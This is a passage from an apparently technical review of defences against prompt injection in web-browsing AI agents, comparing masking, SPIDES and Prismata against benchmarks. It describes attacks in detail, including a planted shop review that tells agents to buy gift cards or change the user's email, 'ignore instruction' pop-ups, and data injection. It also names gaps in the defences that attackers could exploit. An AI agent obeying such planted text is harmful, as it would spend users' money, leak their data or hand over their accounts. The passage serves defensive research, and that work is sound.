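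For the last row, Nikolić and colleagues simulated a mistake by the site owner by labeling the issue description, which contained the attack, as trusted. The agent therefore read the attack in full, and the attack success rate rose to 6%, close to the rate for the defensive prompt. They suggest that the agent did better than an undefended one because its instructions still warn that web content may be malicious.

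These differences are uncertain because the test had only 12 goals, so 17% is about two successes per round and 8% is about one. The error margins of all three nonzero results overlap, so the test doesn't show that masking with one mistake is safer than a defensive prompt, or even than no defence. All three rates would probably be higher with better attacks. After the mistake, the only protection is the model's own resistance, which masking was supposed to make unnecessary.

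Such a mistake is more likely to matter where an attacker can change the content. Mislabeling a product's colour is harmless if no attacker can change it, but an attacker can search a site for the one place where user text appears unmasked and put the attack there.

### Inferring labels from a page without text

Most websites have no such labels today, so Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a model could write them. Showing the page to a model and asking which parts strangers wrote would expose that model to the attacks. For example, an attacker could write a review that claims to be an official notice from the shop.

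They avoid this by removing the text first. The harness replaces each piece of text with a note of its length, such as `[text:length:79]`, and also removes image descriptions, link addresses that contain user text, and scripts. The page's structure remains, including the names developers gave its parts, such as `post-title` or `featured-review`. These names often reveal what an element is for, and attackers usually can't change them.

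A model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads this skeleton and a short description of the site. It then writes CSS selectors, which are patterns that match elements by tag, name or other attributes. For example, the selector `.topic-excerpt` matches every element the developers put in the class `topic-excerpt`. The model looks for anything it missed in two more rounds. The harness then masks every element that matches a selector.

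Nikolić and colleagues compared the results with their own labels on pages from three sites. They counted types of element rather than individual elements, so a hundred reviews in the same format would count as one.

| Site | Correctly masked | Masked unnecessarily | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% ± 3.2 | 15.8% ± 2.5 | 5.8% ± 3.5 |
| Reddit | 99.3% ± 0.5 | 0.7% ± 0.5 | 0.0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% ± 1.1 | 19.2% ± 1.8 | 8.5% ± 1.9 |

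Each row adds up to about 100%, so the last column shows missed types as a share of all types. Dividing the missed types by the sum of the missed and correctly masked ones shows that the model missed about 7% of untrusted types for Booking.com and 10% for GitLab. Unnecessary masking is mostly an inconvenience, since the agent can still ask about what it can't see. Missed types are more serious because the security guarantee requires a correct label on every element. Inferred labels on GitLab therefore reduce the attacker's options but don't support a guarantee.

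Seip and colleagues got much worse results when they tested the same method in October 2026 on 115 saved pages. The method left 44.1% of the untrusted free-text items visible when Qwen3.8-27B wrote the selectors, and 36.7% when GPT-5.6 Luna did. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones because Seip and colleagues counted individual visible items, used more websites, and treated an item as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator could change what it displays. They also have a competing system. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the three original sites were easier than usual.

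SA-CUA reverses the default by hiding the whole screen and using rules to reveal what the operator controls. A missing rule therefore leaves trusted content hidden instead of untrusted content visible. In the developers' own test, no untrusted free text stayed visible, but SA-CUA also hid 76.9% of the trusted items on web pages with Qwen and 56.3% with Luna, compared with about 5% for the selectors from Untrusted Content Masking.

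SA-CUA is also stricter about answers from the quarantined model. Before the agent can read an answer or use it in a consequential action, the harness must check it against something the attacker can't influence, such as the user's request or contact list. This check would have caught `stefan_i_am_the_right_person`, since the user had named `stefan01`. Partly because of this rule, SA-CUA completed only about 50% of the tasks from Nikolić and colleagues' ten sites, compared with about 91% for an undefended agent in the same setup. Seip and colleagues admit that some requests can't pass such a check. Their example is a request to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition, when only the seller's text shows whether it does.

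### Relying on the owner

The guarantee therefore depends on owners labelling their own pages honestly. Nikolić and colleagues defend the honesty assumption by arguing that some party has to be trusted, and that a malicious site can cause harm as soon as it loads, whatever the agent does. They also cite an estimate that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with a reputation to protect. A browser could keep a list of trusted domains and use ordinary filters everywhere else.

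The list would have to apply every time the agent changes site. Masked agents may click a hidden link or button if the task needs it. The sponsored link on the shop page could take the agent to a site T. owns, where T. decides which text counts as trusted.

Owners also have to be willing to do the work. Nikolić and colleagues report that 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site covered all the untrusted regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. They compare this work to adding accessibility tags, which OpenAI asked site owners to do for Atlas. If the number holds for other sites, labeling is far less work than writing a typed interface, and a developer who knows the site could probably do it in a day or two. But the number comes from three sites that the researchers labeled themselves, and it doesn't include upkeep. When a redesign changes the name of the review element, the old selector stops matching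 and the reviews become visible to agents. The owner may not notice, because nothing looks wrong to human visitors.

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, doubts that owners can label everything even if they try. Modern pages run scripts from advertisers, analytics companies and others, and these scripts add and change elements after the page loads. The owner doesn't control what they write and doesn't always know what further scripts they load. A selector for an advertising slot will mask whatever appears in the slot, but not text that the same script writes elsewhere on the page. Iqbal also points out that sites have been slow to adopt established protections such as Content Security Policy, which lets an owner specify where a page's scripts may come from. Nikolić and colleagues use this policy as a model for how owners might declare trust labels.

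Marketplaces such as Booking.com raise a different problem. Hotels write their own names and descriptions there, so a correct mask hides almost everything a traveller would want to compare. If the kettle shop sells on behalf of other companies, the heading "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres" is untrusted too. The agent can still ask whether item 11 is a kettle and whether it holds at least 1.5 litres, but the answers depend on text the seller wrote.

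## SPIDES: labels tracked through the agent's context to each click

Untrusted Content Masking lets the agent act on any answer of the right type, even one that came from T.'s review. SPIDES, which researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, Microsoft and the German research centre CISPA released in October 2026, keeps the label attached to the answer. Once the agent reads the answer, the context becomes Untrusted, and the harness won't place an order without the user's approval. SPIDES also has confidentiality labels, which masking lacks.

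SPIDES adapts FIDES to web pages. FIDES relies on tools that return labelled data and have known effects, but a browser doesn't provide such tools. SPIDES instead gets its labels from websites and evaluates an action mainly by the site it targets. Several people worked on both systems, and Egor Zverev, one of SPIDES's two lead authors, also co-led the work on masking.

### Two attributes and a list of trusted sites

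A site's operator adds two attributes to the page's HTML. `data-ifc-integrity` marks an element as trusted if the operator can vouch for its content, and as untrusted otherwise. `data-ifc-readers` lists who may receive the content, which can be the user alone or the user and certain origins. The kettle page might look roughly like this:

```
<section data-ifc-integrity="trusted">
  <h2>Steel kettle, 1.7 litres</h2>
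  <p>$34.00</p>
  <button>Add to basket</button>
  <p data-ifc-integrity="untrusted">Review by T.: ...</p>
  <a data-ifc-integrity="untrusted">Sponsored: copper kettle ...</a>
  <p data-ifc-readers="user shop">Pay with saved card ending 4417</p>
  <button>Place order</button>
</section>
```

An element without a label inherits the label of the closest labelled element that encloses it, so the heading, price and buttons here are trusted because the section is. If no enclosing element has a label either, the harness treats the element as Trusted and Public, where Public means any origin may receive it.

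The user keeps a list of origins whose operators they trust to label pages. The list could start from an existing database of site reputations. On every other site, the harness ignores any labels and treats all content as Untrusted and Public. An advertisement in an iframe from an unlisted company is therefore Untrusted even on a listed page. Treating unlisted sites as Public assumes that the user has accounts only on listed sites, so unlisted sites hold none of the user's private data.

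SPIDES works with accessibility snapshots, not screenshots. The software that produces them often merges several elements into one line, such as the shop's caption "Latest review:" and the review itself. SPIDES labels each stretch of text within the line separately, so it can hide the review and leave the caption visible.

### What the agent sees, and what a reveal changes

The context label has two parts. $I_{ctx}$ is the integrity of everything the model has read, and $R_{ctx}$ is the set of parties who may receive all of it. The label starts as Trusted and Public. As in FIDES, the harness hides any text that would make this label stricter. For a piece of text $x$ with integrity $I_x$ and readers $R_x$, the rule is:

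$$\text{hide } x \iff (I_{ctx} = \text{Trusted} \,\land\, I_x = \text{Untrusted}) \;\lor\; R_{ctx} \not\subseteq R_x$$

At the start of the kettle task, this hides the review and the advertisement because they are Untrusted, and the card details because only the user and the shop may receive them:

```
[11] heading  "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres"
[12] text     "$34.00"
[13] button   "Add to basket"
[21] text     "[var_1]"
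[30] link     "[var_2]"
[41] text     "[var_3]"
[42] button   "Place order"
```

The agent can use a variable unread or question a quarantined model about it. The answer stays hidden in a new variable, even if it is a single word. To read a value, the agent has to call a tool named `inspect_variable`, which adds the value's label to the context label:

$$I_{ctx} \leftarrow I_{ctx} \sqcup I_x, \qquad R_{ctx} \leftarrow R_{ctx} \cap R_x$$

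Revealing the card details shrinks $R_{ctx}$ to the user and the shop but leaves the context Trusted. Revealing the review makes the context Untrusted but leaves it Public. After that, the harness shows the agent all other public reviews in full, because the context's integrity can't fall any further.

### Two policies for clicking and typing

SPIDES uses the same two policies as FIDES. Suppose an action targets origin $o$ and contains variables with integrity labels $I_1, \dots, I_n$ and reader sets $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The Trusted Action policy, $P_T$, and the Permitted Flow policy, $P_F$, are:

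$$P_T: \quad I_{ctx} \sqcup I_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup I_n = \text{Trusted}$$
$$P_F: \quad o \in R_{ctx} \cap R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

$P_T$ holds if nothing untrusted could have influenced the action. $P_F$ holds if the target may receive everything the agent has read and everything in the action. The agent has 16 tools from Playwright, a program for controlling browsers, and each tool's policy depends on what it could do:

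| Action | On a listed site | On any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page, wait, list open tabs, read network logs | Always allowed | Always allowed |
| Type, fill in a form or choose an option, without submitting | $P_T$ or $P_F$ | $P_T$ or $P_F$ |
| Click, go to an address, press a key, answer a dialog or submit text | $P_T$ | $P_T$ or $P_F$ |
| Run code in the browser | Always blocked | Always blocked |

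If an action fails its policy, the harness sends the user an approval request.

The harness can't determine what a click will do, so it treats every click on a listed site as consequential. It could relax this rule while the user is logged out, but login status is hard to track because a login on one site can carry over to another. On unlisted sites, where the user supposedly has no account, SPIDES assumes that a click can at worst send data to someone who shouldn't have it.

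An action that only sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two policies. If $P_T$ holds, no attacker influenced the decision, so the harness lets the data go anywhere. Otherwise, the data may go only to parties already entitled to it. This rule is a form of robust declassification.

SPIDES also assumes that typing into a form or choosing an option has no consequences until the agent submits the form. This is false on many sites, where settings pages and profile fields often save changes automatically.

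### Buying the kettle with and without the review

Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the steel kettle if it costs less than $40. The agent reads the price, then clicks "Add to basket" and "Place order". Both clicks target a listed site, so both need $P_T$, which holds because the agent has revealed nothing untrusted. The agent doesn't need to read the card details because the shop charges the saved card. The purchase needs no approval, and T.'s review does not affect it.

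Now suppose the user wants the kettle only if the review is good.

| Step | Context label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantined model answers "Does the reviewer recommend the kettle?" | Trusted, Public | The answer goes into `var_4`, unread |
| Agent reveals `var_4` | Untrusted, Public | The agent reads "yes" |
| Agent clicks "Add to basket" | Untrusted, Public | $P_T$ fails, so the harness asks the user |
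| Agent clicks "Place order" | Untrusted, Public | $P_T$ fails, so the harness asks again |

Reducing the review to one word doesn't avoid the approval requests, since the word keeps the review's label.

The agent needs only one approval if it adds the kettle to the basket before revealing the answer. Prudentia gives its planner the policies and the context label so that it can find shortcuts like this, but SPIDES doesn't show its model the labels. If the agent decides against buying the kettle because of T.'s review, the harness has no action to check, so it doesn't ask the user anything.

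The policies may also leave a gap when the agent uses hidden text without revealing it. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize the reviews and post the summary on the shop's forum. The agent can type the hidden summary into the form, because $P_F$ lets public text go anywhere. It can then click "Post", because its context is still Trusted and the click contains no text. T.'s words would be posted under the user's name without an approval request. That seems to conflict with the paper's guarantee that consequential actions and their arguments derive only from Trusted data. The paper doesn't explain whether the harness relabels a form after untrusted text goes into it.

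### MicroNet and its worst-case attacker

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They built it because no existing benchmark combined labels for every element, harmless tasks that move data between sites, and attacks both within and between sites. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the first version, which the team revised dozens of times. The simulated user trusts 16 of the sites, and the team labelled the elements on those sites.

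MicroNet has 56 harmless tasks. In 22 of them, the agent has to move data from one site to another, for example to compare prices. In 15, what the agent should do depends on untrusted or private data, as in the purchase that depends on a review.

There are also 56 attacks, half meant to make the agent take an unauthorised action and half meant to leak private data. In 29 attacks the planted content is in posts by a site's users, in 16 it is in iframes, and in 11 it is on sites the attacker owns. Fifty use instruction injection and six use data injection.

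The instruction-injection test simulates the worst case, in which the model follows the planted instruction. As soon as that instruction reaches the main model, the test software replaces the model's choice with a fixed sequence of browser actions that would achieve the attacker's goal, and the defence has to stop that sequence. The results therefore don't depend on how well today's models resist planted text or how well the researchers wrote it. That dependence is a problem with most of the tests described so far.

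The team couldn't do this for data injection. The attack works through whatever question the agent asks the quarantined model, and the test software can't predict that question or identify which later decision relies on the answer. So in those six scenarios, the models read the false data and produced their own responses. The attack success rates for these scenarios depend partly on how susceptible the tested models were to the particular texts used, and a cleverer attacker might do better.

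### SPIDES against SOPGuard and masking

The comparison used two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5), with five repetitions of every test. SPIDES had an attack success rate of 0% with all five models. The table combines the paper's separate results for each type of task and attack into overall rates.

| Model (October 2026) | Tasks completed: no defence | SPIDES | SOPGuard | Masking | Attacks that succeeded: SOPGuard | Masking |
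|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 57.9% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.1% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 58.2% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 58.2% | 48.9% | 53.2% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 66.1% | 58.2% | 65.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 90.0% | 56.1% | 73.2% | 6.1% |

SOPGuard let through more than half the attacks, but it wasn't designed to stop unwanted purchases or leaks within a site, so this result reflects its narrow scope more than its effectiveness.

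Masking blocked all 50 instruction injections with every model. It failed only on the six data-injection scenarios, where about half the attacks succeeded. The overall attack success rate of 4.6% to 6.8% is low mainly because MicroNet has so few of these scenarios. An attacker who knew that the agent used masking would choose data injection.

The team also tested a version of masking in which the quarantined model can return free text, but only as a hidden variable. This version also blocked all the attacks, and it never asks the user anything. But its agent can't read hidden variables, so it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model. Being able to reveal a value and accept the consequences is therefore an advantage for SPIDES.

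With the two Opus models, SPIDES completed more tasks than the undefended agent because it triggered Anthropic's safety filters less often. The filters blocked some of these models' responses when a task included login details or a phishing message, and SPIDES hid that material from the main model. With the other three models, SPIDES lowered task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points.

Two details of the set-up favor SPIDES. First, the masked agent couldn't ask the user to approve a text answer, although Nikolić and colleagues had given it that option and found that doing so restored the lost tasks on GitLab. Second, all 15 tasks that depend on untrusted or private data use what the paper calls the negative version of the data. This presumably means that the condition in the request isn't met, as when a review is bad and the agent shouldn't buy the product. If so, the right response is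 often to do nothing, which needs no approval. That may help explain why SPIDES completed 92.0% to 98.7% of these tasks, a higher rate than on the other tasks.

#### Approvals and cost

The completion rates assume that the user grants every approval request during harmless tasks. SPIDES made an average of 1.84 requests per completed task, and SOPGuard made 0.22.

SOPGuard asks for approval less often partly because it protects less, so that comparison isn't like for like. Zverev and colleagues therefore used a measure that Kolluri and colleagues had proposed, the share of tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals. They added approval requests to the other defences so that all gave the same guarantees as SPIDES. SOPGuard, for example, had to ask before any consequential action once untrusted content was in its context. With every model, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or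 masking with up to eight approvals per task, and its lead was generally clearest when few approvals were allowed. A user who wants this level of protection will probably see fewer interruptions with SPIDES than with the alternatives.

A task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, depending on the model, and $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. These estimates use September 2026 prices and ignore discounts for repeated input, so real costs would be lower. The masked agent queried its quarantined model 8 to 34 times per task on average, while SPIDES did so one to three times.

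SPIDES agents also revealed between 1.10 and 2.73 variables per task, although only 15 of the 56 tasks require the agent to act on hidden data. Some of these reveals were probably unnecessary, and an agent that avoided them might need fewer approvals.

### One safe transfer and one unsafe post

Two MicroNet scenarios show why it matters that SPIDES does more than compare origins. In one harmless task, the agent checks whether a discount on a speaker is genuine. It reads the offer on a deals site and looks up the regular price on a shopping search engine, so it has to carry the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard interrupted the user in all 25 runs, with 33 requests in total. SPIDES made no requests in 21 runs and nine across the other four, for reasons such as the agent revealing a variable or trying to run code in the browser.

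In one of the attacks, a private message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile are on the same site, so SOPGuard detected no violation, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

SPIDES blocked all 25, but its confidentiality policy, $P_F$, didn't help. It let the agent type the address into the profile because the social network is allowed to receive it. SPIDES stopped the leak by blocking the click on "Save changes", which needs $P_T$. The agent had already read the attacker's message, so its context was Untrusted and the click failed that check.

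Reader lists name origins, so they can't distinguish a private settings page from a public profile on the same site. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that this could allow some leaks within a site. A profile that saves as the user types would be one case, because there would be no click on "Save changes" to block.

### A shop that hasn't labelled its pages

The researchers wrote the labels used in all of these results and didn't test SPIDES with missing or wrong labels. On the real web, the user would have to decide what to do about a shop that has no labels.

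If the user lists the shop, every unlabelled element counts as Trusted and Public. The agent reads T.'s review in full, the context stays Trusted, and T. can get the agent to buy gift cards without an approval request. If the user leaves the shop off the list, the review counts as Untrusted, but a click on "Place order" requires only that $P_T$ or $P_F$ hold. The context is Public, so $P_F$ holds and the order goes through. SPIDES therefore doesn't protect the user from T. at an unlabelled shop where the user has an account, and the only safe course is not to use the agent there.

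A partly labelled shop has a milder form of the same problem, because anything the operator forgets to label counts as Trusted. Scripts from advertisers and other outside companies make such gaps likely. Iqbal notes that browsers treat everything these scripts add to a page as the site's own content, so on a listed site, a script's unlabelled text would inherit the site's trust. Forgetting a confidentiality label is also unsafe, because an unlabelled card number counts as Public.

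Zverev and colleagues argue that labelling wouldn't burden most operators much, because sites already supply similar information for accessibility tools such as screen readers. But *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that 95.9% of the top million home pages had detectable accessibility failures in 2026, only slightly fewer than the 97.8% in 2019. The average page had 56.1 errors, up from 51 a year earlier, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*. Sites with failures may still put some work into accessibility, and an operator might take more care over a label that protects customers' money. Still, these counts show how hard it is to keep this sort of markup complete, and SPIDES needs more of it than masking does, because someone also has to decide which origins may receive each private item.

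### The user who always knows

SPIDES requests the user's approval for an order that follows an untrusted review, rather than evaluating the order itself. The attack tests used a simulated user that made no mistakes. It refused every step of the attacker's fixed sequences. For data injection, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the attacker's text had influenced the action, and the simulated user refused if it had. The 0% attack success rate therefore shows that no attack got past SPIDES without an approval request, but not that a person would have refused.

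A person would know much less. An order for gift cards would seem odd to them, but a request to buy the copper kettle after T.'s false recall notice would look ordinary.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some idea of how people handle such requests. Claude Code is a programming agent that asks before running commands, and its users approve 97% of these requests. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment replaced one of each tester's ordinary requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

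There are reasons to expect shoppers to do better than the testers, who weren't risking their own code. Most people also understand a purchase more easily than a shell command, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its own classifier. An agent that asks about twice per task is unlikely to reach 50 requests in one session, so the earlier figure is more relevant. But 17% is still very far from the perfect user in the SPIDES tests, even though the command the testers saw was meant to be obviously dangerous.

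### Private data in a Trusted context

Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the kettle and then post a question about it on a forum. The agent reveals the user's home address while checking the delivery details, and includes it in the question by mistake. The address's label allows only the user and the shop to receive it. SPIDES still lets the post through, because the agent has read nothing untrusted and $P_T$ holds.

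FIDES allows the same thing, and Costa and colleagues defend it by arguing that a release from a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional". That is reasonable if the only concern is an attacker. But they also point out that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, and that those mistakes can do damage similar to an attack's. Microsoft, where most of the SPIDES team works, advises designers to assume that a model's mistake could do anything the agent can do at a user's request.

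Agents make this kind of mistake even without an attacker. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents 180 tasks on Amazon and eBay. The prompts included emails or chat histories that mixed useful details with private ones the task didn't need. In one illustration, a user needs glucose test strips, and the agent searches for strips "for recently divorced women". Over 1,080 runs with GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, all the agents disclosed irrelevant details, about five times as often through what they clicked and browsed as through what they typed. Telling the agents to be careful didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

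The exact counts may not mean much, because the models are old and another model, GPT-4o-mini, did much of the judging. But SPIDES has no rule that would have stopped these disclosures. It labels the user's own prompt as Trusted and Public, so both policies hold for anything the agent takes from it. Putting the emails in a separate, labelled document would hide them at first, but once the agent revealed them, $P_T$ alone would still let it send the details anywhere.

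SOPGuard does better in some of these cases. When an agent copies private content from an embedded page into a summary, as happened in the tests by Wang and colleagues, SOPGuard catches it because the origins differ. SPIDES would catch it only if the summary also included untrusted text. MicroNet can't show this difference because every leak it tests for involves an attacker.

Requiring actions that send private data to satisfy both policies would fix this, because the forum post would then trigger an approval request. Costa and colleagues describe this stricter combination as an option. The user would also have to approve harmless releases, such as giving a delivery address to a shop that isn't yet on the address's list of readers. Zverev and colleagues didn't measure how many more requests this would cause.

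## Prismata: ownership labels inferred from the top of the page down

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released Prismata in July 2026. It needs no labels from the site, so it can work on the unlabelled kettle shop where SPIDES can't protect the user. A language model infers who wrote each element of the page and records that party in an ownership label. The harness then removes some elements, makes others read-only, and lets the agent operate the rest.

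Zverev and colleagues argue that only a site's operator can supply labels this fine-grained, and warn that automated labelling may introduce errors. Prismata accepts that the model will make mistakes, and aims to limit how an attacker can cause them and how far they can spread.

### The labeller has to read the page

Planted text can deceive a model that reads a page to label it, just as it can deceive the agent. Untrusted Content Masking avoids this by removing the text first. Prismata keeps the text but controls the order in which the labeller sees it.

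The top-down order follows the structure of the DOM, which is a tree. Developers usually build a container, give it a name such as `customer-reviews`, and have the site put strangers' text inside it. T. controls the words in the review but not the containers around it, so a labeller that starts at the top of the tree usually reaches the developer's name for the container before anything T. wrote. Accessibility standards and search engines both encourage this kind of structure, so site owners already have some reason to maintain it.

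Prismata also rejects the older split between a planner and a quarantined model as too strict for web pages. Every click names an element on the untrusted page, so whatever chooses the click needs to know something about that page. The paper even claims that every browsing task depends on data the agent finds along the way, but the annotators who reviewed WebArena for Piet and colleagues found no task where the agent had to take its next steps from something it read. The two teams disagree mainly because Piet and colleagues assumed that each site had a typed interface, whereas Prismata has to work with clicks.

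### The policy, the action gate and Biba parsing

Before the agent sees the page, a policy model reads the user's request and nothing else. It decides which parties' content the task needs. Prismata sorts content into four classes by owner:

- the site's developers
- public users, such as reviewers
- hosted parties, such as companies selling through the site
- external embeds, such as advertisements

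For the kettle task, the policy might let the agent operate the developers' elements, let it read public users' content, and remove external embeds. T. can't influence this choice because the policy model never receives page content.

The action gate then decides whether each control, such as a button or text box, is within the task's scope. It receives the user's request and, from the page, only the control's critical path, the chain of elements from the top of the DOM down to the control.

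Biba parsing infers who owns each element. The labeller first sees and labels only the top element. The harness locks that label, reveals the next element on the path, and queries the labeller again. Elements further down and on neighbouring branches stay hidden. When the labeller finds a sign that a stranger's content is about to begin, everything below inherits that label without further model queries. An element can never have more privilege than the one that contains it.

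Each element $e$ therefore gets two capabilities, and the harness enforces the lower one:

$$\text{cap}(e) = \min\bigl(\text{cap}_{\text{gate}}(e),\ \text{cap}_{\text{Biba}}(e)\bigr)$$

Ordinary code removes the elements that the policy excludes and rejects any action that exceeds an element's capability, so if the agent proposes a forbidden click, the click never reaches the browser.

### A review and an account-settings button

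Suppose T.'s review tells shopping agents to open the account settings and change the user's email address to T.'s. If that worked, T. could probably reset the password and take over the account. The relevant part of the shop page might look like this:

```
body
  header
    nav  class="account-menu"
      button  "Account settings"
  main  class="product-page"
    heading  "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres"
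    button   "Add to basket"
    section  class="customer-reviews"
      article
        text    "Review by T.: ..."
        button  "Helpful"
```

Biba parsing reaches T.'s review through `body`, `main` and `section`. The first two look like the developers' work. The third is named `customer-reviews`, so the labeller assigns it to public users. The article inside inherits that label, which means the labeller classifies the review without reading its text.

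When the action gate checks the account-settings button, it receives `body`, `header`, the account menu and the button, along with the request to buy a good kettle for less than $40. Buying a kettle doesn't require changing the account settings, so the gate should classify the button as out of scope. T.'s instruction is on another branch of the tree, so it has no effect on that decision.

| Element | Action gate | Biba parsing | What the agent can do |
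|---|---|---|---|
| "Account settings" button | Outside the task | Developer | Can't click it |
| "Add to basket" button | Needed for the task | Developer | Can click it |
| T.'s review | Not a control | Public user | Can read it |
| "Helpful" button | Outside the task | Public user, inherited | Can't click it |

The agent does read T.'s instruction, and it may even try to follow it. The harness then rejects the click on "Account settings".

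The shop's developers wrote the "Helpful" button, so its inherited label is wrong. Prismata's design allows such mistakes. A model that could look at an element's contents before labelling it would probably be more accurate, but it would also be easier to deceive.

The minimum rule matters when a control's path contains an attacker's words. If T. could put a link in the review with the text "Required step before buying a kettle", the action gate would have to read that text to judge the link, and might be misled by it. But Biba parsing would already have labelled the link read-only based on the container above it. That label overrides the gate's approval, so the agent still couldn't click.

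Some tasks need the page controls that this rule blocks. If a user asks the agent to upvote the most helpful answer on a forum, the upvote button may be inside a stranger's post. The policy would then have to let the agent operate public users' content, which would remove much of the protection. The team admits that some tasks need full capabilities on every kind of content, and suggests that future systems give such tasks to a quarantined web agent.

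### When planted text can reach the labeller

The security argument divides attacks into three cases. In Case 1, the planted text isn't on the control's critical path. The action gate receives the same input with or without the attack, so the attack can't change its decision.

In Case 2, the text is on the path, but a structural cue comes before it, like `customer-reviews` above, so Biba parsing locks the untrusted label before the attack appears.

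Case 3 covers text that is on the path with no earlier cue. Suppose the shop lets sellers name a product bundle and puts that name in the label of a plainly named container that holds a button. Both the gate and the labeller would read the seller's words while judging the button. They might still judge it correctly, but the argument no longer guarantees that they will. The planted text can affect only the controls below it, because it isn't on the path to any others.

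The team collected 5,664 pages to find out how common Case 3 is. Half came from Common Crawl, an archive of public websites, with one page from each of 2,832 popular domains. The other half came from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. One language model marked the content that didn't come from developers, and another searched the path to each piece for the first cue that such content was coming.

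| Paths to untrusted content | Number | Share of all paths |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90,408 | 100% |
| With something below that an agent could click or fill in | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| Of those, with no earlier cue | 94 | 0.10% |
| Of those, not ordinary links | 15 | 0.017% |

Most untrusted content is just text, which can't contain a button. This is good evidence that the structure Prismata relies on is common, but the last two rows look better than they should.

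Removing the links depends on two assumptions. The first is that following a link within a site changes nothing on the site's server. Web standards recommend this, but on a site that doesn't follow the recommendation, a link could still change the user's basket or account. The second is that links to different sites don't matter, because Prismata targets attacks that misuse features of the site the agent is already on. But Prismata's own attack tests use pop-ups that lead to a malicious website, and a click on one counts as a successful attack. By that standard, the 94 cases are the more relevant number.

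The rate per page also matters, because an attacker can look for a site with a suitable gap and isn't assigned a path at random. The 94 cases amount to about one for every 60 pages in the collection, and the 15 to about one for every 380. Gaps at these rates are rare on any one page, but an attacker searching the whole web would find many.

Language models did the counting, after the team had adjusted the first model's instructions by checking pages by hand. If that model mistook an advertisement for the shop's own content, the advertisement would be missing from the 90,408 paths. Prismata's labeller could easily make the same mistake, so the count may leave out some of the labeller's most likely failures. The second model also had an easier job than the labeller. Its paths had already been identified as leading to untrusted content, so it only had to find the clue, whereas the labeller has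 to recognise the clue before seeing what follows.

### Pop-up attacks on WebArena

The main attack tests used fake pop-ups, which *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) had tested on agents that read screenshots. Agents using five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clicked the pop-ups 86% of the time on average. The attacker normally knew what the user had asked for. When the attacker had to guess this from the screen, GPT-4o's click rate on web tasks fell from 62.1% to 8.0%.

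Prismata's developers wrote three text versions for WebArena, also related to the user's task. The "shortcut" pop-up offers a one-click solution, "fake completion" claims that the agent has already finished, and "ignore instruction" tells the agent to disregard its task. All three try to send the agent to a malicious site. The agent used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from March 2026, and results are averaged over three runs.

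| Attack | Attack success rate, undefended | With Prismata | Task completion rate, undefended | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Fake completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instruction | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

Once the pop-ups appeared, an undefended agent completed almost no tasks, while one defended by Prismata completed about five times as many.

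But the attack success rate is this low partly because the agent ignored some attacks that Prismata had missed. Prismata itself removed the pop-up or made it read-only in 93.1% of steps on average, and in 88.4% for the shortcut attack. Prismata is designed on the assumption that a model may obey whatever it reads, so the remaining 7% is more worrying than the 0.7% attack success rate. A better-written pop-up might have led the agent to click in more of those steps.

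Pop-ups are also fairly easy for this design to stop. The attacker's text is in a block that the task doesn't need, and the agent has to click on that same block for the attack to succeed, so the harness can delete the block with little harm to the task. T.'s attack is harder to stop, because the user wants the agent to read reviews and the buttons T. wants it to click belong to the shop.

Without an attack, Prismata reduced task completion by 3.3 percentage points, or about 11% of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. This loss is modest, but the agent was weak. Even the full GPT-5.4 completed only 33.6% of WebArena tasks in the team's setup. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the same model scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified using both the DOM and screenshots. The benchmark versions differ, so comparing the scores doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. A more capable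 agent would attempt longer tasks with more controls, and the results don't show how often Prismata would interfere with those tasks.

### WASP and the adaptive tests

WASP is closer to T.'s attack because its planted text is meant to make the agent misuse features of GitLab and Reddit. The team tested its 21 attacker goals in two settings. Against the undefended agent, one attack succeeded in the first setting and none in the second. With Prismata, none succeeded in either.

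The successful attack appears to have used the site's own account page to change the user's email address. Blocking it is a good demonstration of the action gate. But the difference between one success in 42 attempts and none in 42 is too small to measure how well Prismata works.

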